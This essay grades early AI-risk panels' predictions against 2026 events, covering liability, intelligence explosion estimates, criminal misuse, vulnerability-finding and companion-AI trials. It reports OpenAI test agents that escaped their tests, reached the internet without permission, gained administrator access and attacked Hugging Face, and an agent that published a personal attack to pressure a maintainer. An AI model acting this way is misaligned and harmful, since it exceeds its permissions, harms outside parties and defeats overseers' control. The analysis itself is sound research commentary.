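The panel's prediction about goals is best judged correct for the years just after 2016 and undecided for the period to 2030. The reassurance that the panel drew from it has more clearly failed. The panel mentioned the absence of long-term goals while explaining why AI was not an imminent threat, but the agents in July did real damage pursuing a goal that was not their own and lasted a few days. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had argued in 2015 that a system needs no goal beyond its task to act dangerously, and the incident supports their argument.

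The panel's doubt that near-term systems would choose to harm people also held up for some years, but by 2026 some real cases had called it into question. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind. That looks like choosing to harm someone, in the ordinary sense of the words. The Hugging Face case is a weaker example, because the harm was a by-product of trying to pass a test.

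The weakness of this judgement is its wording. "Choose to inflict harm" suggests malice, and does not cover a system that is merely indifferent to the people in its way. Yudkowsky and colleagues had named indifference as the main worry six years before the panel reported.

### Liability for behaviour that nobody expected

A less famous warning in AI100's policy chapter has held up well. The panel warned that AI might behave "in ways designers do not expect", and that this would strain tort law, because courts generally award compensation only for foreseeable harm. The panel feared that courts might assign blame arbitrarily, or find nobody liable and leave an innocent victim to bear the cost. It expected manufacturers' responsibility to grow as people had less control over what machines did. Criminal law posed a further problem because it usually requires intent. In 2009 the group on legal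 issues had already discussed who should be liable for "costly, unforeseen behaviors".

OpenAI's own report contains evidence both for and against the view that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable. It describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and says that the agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that nobody had known about. But it also shows that there were warnings:

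- In May agents in training began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet without permission.
- On 26 June agents gained administrator access to an internal system.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to the tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop them.
- On 4 July the agents' activity put the internal system out of action. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

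OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The events of May and June are important because courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not its exact course. But hindsight bias could make the attack look more predictable to a court than it was to the staff on call in June.

The panel was right that AI would behave in ways its designers did not expect. Its fears about how courts would respond cannot be judged until courts have decided such cases. The problem may also shrink with experience, because a developer in 2016 could truthfully say that nobody had seen AI agents break out of a test and attack another company, and that defence will be much harder to make after July 2026.

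## The doubt about self-improving AI

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

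Good was too confident when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. He gave a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but not to expect the improvements to come faster each time. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress could slow down even with machines doing all the work.

Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" in 2009, but also that some panel members wanted research to define the term better and to describe "different classes of such accelerating intelligences". Yudkowsky, one of the critics of 2010 and not a panel member, later made an early attempt at this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which discusses what happens when a mind reinvests its intelligence in improving itself. He still called the subject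 "an open problem".

### A definition that researchers can test

A useful definition has to distinguish progress that speeds up from progress that only continues. One way is to use *r*, the number of times software capability doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software capability here means how much research a fixed set of computers can do when running the latest AI.

Each doubling of capability requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one. If the software itself does the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

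2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how many months each of the first five takes.

| Doubling | *r* = 1.25 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 12 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 12 | 24.0 |

Good's explosion needs *r* to be above 1. Below 1, the software keeps improving, but ever more slowly.

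The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that twice the research capacity produces twice the research in a given time, and that *r* stays the same. Above all, it assumes that a shortage of computing power never slows the research. But *r* can't stay at 1.25 forever, because infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than eight years. Physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

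*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version. Two of its co-authors, Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, sat on the 2009 panel. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". It also separates explosions driven by software alone from those that need better chips, the kind of distinction some panelists had asked for. Software matters more in the near term because developers can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years.

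Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

These estimates are shaky. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent range includes values below 1. The calculation also uses an average that implies doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although extra researchers often duplicate one another's work. And the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so it may have produced some of the gains credited to research.

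### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

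Some of Anthropic's tests are closer to research than to routine programming. In one, a model must make the code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In another experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

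Choosing what to work on remains harder for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models for the next step. Another model, which was given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time. The comparison favoured Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor.

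It is much less clear how much all this speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. A reader's comment on a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa helps explain why. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project still needs the same amounts of coding and other work. Even instant coding could then only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise means people are writing more code for each project or taking on work that was not worth doing before.

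When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI sped up research engineering only about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic.

There is good reason to distrust surveys of this kind. METR reviewed one in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people judge their own speed-up badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports METR's randomised trial of 16 developers, who took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The trial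 tested much weaker tools on projects the developers knew well, so it is poor evidence about the agents of late 2026, but it is still a strong reason not to measure productivity by asking people.

### Whether progress has sped up

A faster pace of improvement in AI models would be better evidence than how busy programmers are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure that pace with unusual access to one company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models)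 did not explain the change.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors), Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding most relevant to future progress.

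The result surprised people who had been following the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. In a separate review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

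Even a true doubling would not show that Good's feedback loop is running, because a new tool can raise the pace of work once without raising it further. In an explosion, the pace keeps rising because each system speeds up work on the next.

### The dispute over computing power

If AI systems became as good at AI research as the best people, and cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies employ a few thousand people. The 20 million figure is based on estimates by Chan and colleagues that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000 tokens.

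But these researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments, and running the researchers themselves would use computers too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this objection depends on whether research labour and computing power are complements, so that adding one helps little without adding the other, as with extra cooks in a kitchen with one oven. If labour can substitute for computing power, perhaps because better researchers need fewer experiments, the objection is much weaker.

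Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not by themselves remove the limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but nobody knows the limits of that method.

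The history of algorithms gives the sceptics some support. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. They assumed that an algorithm's advantage is the same at every scale.

That assumption is probably wrong for the most important case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 gives an advantage of about 91 times. Much of that gain would not have appeared if computing power had stayed fixed. Automated researchers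 working with a fixed stock of computers might therefore find far smaller efficiency gains than the recent record suggests.

Barnett (2025) found opposing evidence in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models and estimated the computing power used to develop each. About half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the amount used to train GPT-2 in 2019. But his list covers successes, so it may leave out the computing power used on ideas that failed, and the amount needed for the more demanding innovations was doubling every year.

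Companies have begun to publish more data on their own progress, but not yet the kind that would settle this dispute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, shared the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI had shared its own record a month earlier. Loss falls over time in both records, but the curves alone can't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms rather than more computing power.

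Other limits don't depend on computing power. If a tenth of research work can't be sped up, research as a whole can become at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Training runs can also take three months or more. These limits allow a large acceleration but might stop it well short of Good's explosion. The evidence makes some further acceleration likely but doesn't settle whether the explosion will happen.

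### Grading the 2009 doubt

No intelligence explosion had occurred by December 2026, which is still consistent with the panel's doubt. Even METR's central estimate implies two years of progress in one, far less than years of progress in months. Chan and colleagues also judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though they think newer systems are approaching it.

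But the process the panel doubted has partly begun. In 2009 the idea of machines improving machines rested almost entirely on arguments like Good's. AI systems now write most of the code at a leading developer and run experiments that help to improve their successors, while people still choose most of the goals. In 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz objected that computational complexity would prevent an intelligence explosion, which can be read as a prediction that *r* would be below 1. The best current estimates suggest that *r* is above 1, but too weakly to refute that prediction.

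The panel's wording was poor, because it gave neither a date nor a definition. Its first group also wanted to reassure the public, while some members said that researchers still had to define the idea before they could understand how likely it was. Those members had the better position.

The advice to define the idea was sound, and following it sooner would have helped. Ho and Whitfill still use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research effort when they estimate *r*. Better estimates need figures on how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI that does research. Chan and colleagues, including Horvitz, now want governments to consider making companies report these figures.

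## The early warning about criminal and hostile use

The 2009 panel's warning about misuse was its most specific, and it has held up well. Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, wrote that people, organisations and "hostile governments" might use advances in AI for malevolent purposes. They thought future viruses and worms might learn, reason and draw on a growing number of sources of information about people. Such software might study a person or an organisation for a long time and then take "costly actions in a sophisticated and potentially secretive manner". They knew of no such case, but they wanted early work on computer security, cryptography, intrusion detection and user modelling, in which software builds a profile of what a person knows, wants and does.

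The New York Times reported that the scientists had paid particular attention to the risk that criminals could exploit AI systems as soon as researchers developed them. Its two examples were a synthetic voice that could pass for human and AI that mined smartphones for personal information.

In his 2014 memo, Horvitz called the danger "criminal AI" and expected governments as well as gangs to build it. He imagined malware that would follow people across their devices and online services, run experiments to improve its skills, and then commit stealthy crimes such as financial attacks.

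### Why misuse got more attention than loss of control

The panel had no evidence of either danger, but it had some good reasons for treating them differently. One was that thieves and spies already wanted to break into computers, so nobody had to explain why they would use AI if it helped. To take loss of control seriously, the members would also have had to accept an argument about why a machine might act against the people running it.

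Existing malware made the criminal threat easier to imagine. The New York Times reported that the scientists' examples included worms and viruses that "defy extermination" and had reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. These examples also blur the distinction between criminal use and loss of control, because a worm written by a criminal is already out of control if nobody can remove it.

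The panel could also name useful defensive work, such as better intrusion detection. Security researchers already knew how to begin, and the work would be worth doing even if criminals never used AI. This only partly distinguishes criminal use from loss of control, because the panel also recommended research on verifying complex systems, which is relevant to loss of control.

These reasons justify giving misuse priority, but they don't justify the panel's reassurance about loss of control. The two dangers have since become less distinct, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any criminal directing them.

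### How little the 2016 report added

AI100's first panel gave deliberate attacks very little space. The panel wrote in half a sentence of its overview that the potential to abuse AI "must be acknowledged and addressed", then turned to the benefits. In its chapter on public safety, it gave cybersecurity one sentence, noting that machine learning "is making an impact". The panel treated AI in that chapter mainly as a means of defence, and named the detection of credit card fraud as one of AI's more successful uses.

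The panel's assignment partly explains this, because it left out military uses, and with them many attacks by governments. But fraud and hacking happen in any North American city, and the panel included Milind Tambe, whose 2009 group had discussed malware.

The panel did make one recommendation that helps defenders, which was for governments to remove obstacles to research on the security of AI systems. US laws on computer fraud and copyright left it unclear whether academics and journalists could take a company's AI system apart to examine it.

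### Voices that pass for human

In October 2016, a month after AI100 published its report, John Markoff of The New York Times described a phone call in which a computer imitates the voice of an ageing mother and says she has forgotten her banking password. The Loop's *As artificial intelligence evolves, so does its criminal potential* (2016) quotes his judgement that this was "still science fiction — but just barely".

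Less than three years later, in March 2019, criminals used AI software to imitate the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer €220,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report that cited the company's insurer. In early 2024 Hong Kong police described a much larger fraud, in which an employee paid out about $25 million after a video call with people who looked and sounded like senior colleagues. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim.

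Total losses are hard to measure because victims often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic. But the cases show that the 2009 concern was realistic. They also show that AI didn't need to be very intelligent to be useful to criminals, who were already impersonating bosses and relatives and only needed software to supply the voice.

### The first AI-run attacks

The closest match to the panel's main warning came sixteen years later. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that the company had detected an espionage campaign using its Claude model in mid-September 2025. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

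Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The model sometimes invented login details or reported public information as secret, and Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This is one company's account of the misuse of its own product, and Anthropic also sells Claude as a tool for defenders. But admitting that spies had used its model was not obviously good for business, and evidence from another company soon supported the general picture. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Google had found the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working "zero-day" exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw before the software's maker can fix it. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but their own errors probably hindered them.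 Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and the maker issued a fix.

The 2009 prediction has therefore come true, though the panel said only that it would happen "one day". The panel was less accurate about the form of the threat. It imagined malware that carried its own intelligence, whereas the spies in 2025 used a general-purpose model that ran on a company's computers. Anthropic could therefore monitor how people used the model and ban accounts, which it did during its ten-day investigation. The panel had not expected defenders to have this advantage, and they lose it when criminals can download a model and run it themselves.

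Horvitz and Selman wrote mostly about software that learned about people. They did not mention AI that searches other software for flaws, which had become the more noticeable development by 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the surge in software flaws

A flaw in a program can let an attacker steal data or take over a computer. Defenders look for the same flaws to repair them, so a model good at finding them helps both sides. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

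In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure important software first. The project began with about 50 partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it identified over 10,000 serious flaws in its first month and then expanded to about 150 more organisations.

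The restriction was meant to let defenders prepare before attackers had the same tool, which fits the spirit of the 2009 advice. How much it achieved depends on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he was right, the restriction kept a better means of attack away from criminals but did little to stop them finding flaws with other models.

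Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that the organisations that number software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

Part of the increase comes from changes in record-keeping. *Vulnerability Forecast Update* gives the example of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which published 449 percent more flaws in a year after it enlarged its team and began numbering older flaws. VulnCheck's output rose by 3,119 percent as it worked through a backlog of flaws that nobody else had numbered.

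Such changes can't explain the increase at Microsoft, however. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to figures from Cisco's security researchers, Talos, cited in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. They had already exploited three of the flaws in Microsoft's September release when it came out, and one of those in the October release. Loupia reports that the share of flaws attackers exploit across all software has stayed near 1.4 percent. For 2025, CyberScoop cites an earlier VulnCheck count of 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000, or about 1 percent.

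Even when the share of flaws that attackers use stays steady, the number they use doubles if the total doubles. Three organisations that track exploitation give different estimates of how much it has grown.

| Organisation | Growth in recorded flaws | Growth in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, 2026 to mid-November against all of 2025 | more than 100% | more than 100%, if the share is steady |
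| Cisco Talos, year to October 2026 | 105% | 37% |
| Google, monthly figures | more than 100% between January and August 2026 | 71%, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in January to August 2026 |

The organisations use different lists. Talos counts additions to the US government cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks. The Google figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as summarised in Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). All three sets of figures point to a real rise in exploitation, and the two direct counts suggest it has been slower than the rise in discovery. Google also found that zero-day exploitation had risen only from eight cases a month to eleven.

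Flaws that researchers found with AI show a similar pattern. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's view that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation. That is probably right, but the 1 percent figure is weak evidence for it. Researchers publish the flaws they find, while criminals keep theirs secret. A list of known AI discoveries therefore comes mostly from defenders and leaves out the criminals' discoveries, which matter most.

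The number of flaws is also a poor measure of damage, since a single flaw in a widely used program can do more harm than thousands of others. Google recorded 350 high-risk flaws in August, up from 131 in January, though these were only 3 percent of the total.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Attackers can still use a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired. The best public evidence on repairs comes from Project Glasswing, because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). Volunteers maintain much of this software.

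VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, is the most detailed criticism of the project. The breakdown below is Garrity's, as reported in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Not yet in the public ledger | 30,617 |
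| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| In the ledger but not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| **Total** | **37,966** |

The fixes come to 0.6 percent of the findings, which Garrity called "a staggering failure". In the previous two months, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Garrity also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic since the project began, about 0.5 percent of all flaws published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited two of the 442.

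The comparison with all 37,966 findings is unfair to the maintainers, who can't repair flaws they haven't been told about. It mostly measures Anthropic's backlog. In October the company said it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to confirm the rest.

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and found them accurate but selective. Anthropic counts 629 flaws, or 12 percent of the 5,087 it had reported, for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to its report. Only 217 of the 629 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. In May the share was 6 percent, or 97 of 1,596, according to the company's page as quoted in the message *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). If both figures measure the same thing, the repair rate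 has doubled but is still low. Anthropic describes patches as a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed flaws, but one that lags because repairs take time.

Cornelißen also points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. These could be a large part of the project's benefit, but outsiders can't check. VulnCheck has a reason to be harsh because it sells data on software flaws, and Anthropic has a reason to be generous.

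The dispute about quality is harder to settle. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of Anthropic's findings, about a sixth of the total, and Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of those are genuine. That figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had a much worse experience. Of 34 reports from Anthropic that curl had published, 19 did not describe security flaws, six described minor ones and nine were still awaiting assessment.

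The two results may not conflict. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once. That helps projects with enough people to sort through the reports, but it shifts the checking from a rich company to maintainers who are often unpaid. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

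Cornelißen describes a slower approach. His much smaller project checked each of 120 findings before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. He is reporting on his own work, and the method could not quickly clear a backlog of 30,000. But the repair rate suggests that maintainers will act on reports they can trust.

Delay also carries a risk, because someone else, possibly a criminal, may find the same flaw first. Garrity had warned that this became more likely the longer a finding waited, and the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November.

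### Whether the defensive research came in time

Researchers were working on automated defence years before the first reported AI-run espionage campaign. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which computers found and repaired software flaws without human help. In the final of a later DARPA contest, in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. There is little sign that the 2009 panel prompted this work, and governments and companies already had strong reasons to pay for computer security.

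Detection has been less timely. Anthropic detected and stopped the 2025 espionage campaign only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets. In the case Google reported in May 2026, the criminals' own mistakes seem to have helped as much as any defence.

The contest results also help explain what went wrong with repairs. AI systems could fix most of the flaws they found, but the organisers had prepared the software and could test the results automatically. In real projects, somebody has to confirm that the flaw exists, make sure the repair doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. *Vulnerability Forecast Update* also concludes that the limit is now people's capacity "to verify, coordinate, and patch". The panel's list of research topics covered ways to recognise attackers and keep them out but did not mention the people who would have to repair old software.

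The balance could still shift towards defenders. Talos expects the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code, which would leave fewer for attackers to find. That depends on maintainers fixing the flaws, and in November most of those Anthropic had reported were still unfixed.

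## The questions about simulated feeling, persuasion and privacy

The 2009 panel named research that would help with crime, but it mostly asked questions about machines that simulate feeling. Horvitz did the same for persuasion and privacy in his 2014 memo. Questions can't turn out to be true or false, but they can be judged by whether they identified something that later mattered and whether they gave anyone something to do.

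### Machines that "appear to care and nurture"

In 2009 the group on ethical and legal issues discussed systems that "synthesize believable affect, feelings, and personality". It asked what would happen if machines appeared to care about people but had no such feelings. Horvitz and Selman reported that the group saw value in more research, with help from ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. Horvitz and Selman did not say whether such machines would do harm, or when people might start using them. The subject was still remote four years later, when Bryson wrote that most AI was "not feigning personal agency".

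A British group went further in September 2010. At a meeting held by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities, the group drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. Boden, Bryson and colleagues reprinted the rules in a journal in 2016 as *Principles of Robotics*. Under the fourth rule, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to "exploit vulnerable users", and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". A popular version, reproduced in History of Information's *Ethical principles for Designers, Builders and Users of Robots*, also mentions "dependency".

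The group did not object to companionship itself, and thought robot toys could comfort people who were unable to keep pets. It worried that once an owner became attached, the manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs and charge for meeting them. It therefore held that owners should always have a way to "lift the curtain" and find out what the robot is, perhaps through a bar code or a public register. The group found this rule the hardest of the five to word.

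By 2016, the AI100 panel expected conversation with robots and other entertainment systems to become steadily more human-like, and the systems to develop "emotion, empathy". If this means the appearance of emotion, the forecast came true well before 2030. The forecast is in the chapter on entertainment, where the panel also worried that people were spending less time with one another.

### Trials of attachment

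The most informative trial is from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal workings of one language model to produce versions with five levels of warmth. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

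The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first five rows are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference for warm versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 |
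| Emotional health after four weeks | none |
| Social health after four weeks | none detectable |

People found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed, but they grew sadder about conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which someone wants a thing more while enjoying it less. About 23 percent of participants showed this pattern in their questionnaire answers, which do not amount to a diagnosis. The warm versions produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal and emotional topics.

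The trial didn't find that warm AI damaged participants' health on average. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful. Participants talked to the AI for only a few minutes a day, which may be too little to show how it affects heavy users, and the trial included no children.

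It also casts doubt on the EPSRC remedy of telling people that they are talking to a machine, which may prevent deception but not dependence. Participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, and most did not believe that AI is conscious, but the warm versions increased their attachment.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a trial that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. The effects were small. Personal conversations made people lonelier than open ones but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, though these advantages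 faded with heavy use.

The study's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so they could not rule out other causes for these changes, such as the holidays.

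Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. People felt better because they felt heard. In a six-week study, students assigned a wellness companion improved more than students who were not. In another study, texting daily with a randomly chosen student reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI, though the students had first met briefly in person, which may have helped.

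### Long-term users

Trials last weeks, but some people have talked to the same AI character for years. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to continue, to treat it more as a companion and to tell it more about themselves. Those most engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people and reported lower well-being.

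The links were weak. Early use had no direct association with later well-being, and the indirect association was only two or three hundredths of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot displaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to the chatbot. An earlier survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), found that heavier overall chatbot use was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. What people use a chatbot for may therefore matter more than how much they use it.

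In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of emotional reliance on AI, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI chose the definition and did the counting itself.

### Courts and new laws

Several families have sued Character.AI's maker. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia alleged in October 2024 that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app maker's website, the judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling fits AI100's expectation that product liability would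 become more important.

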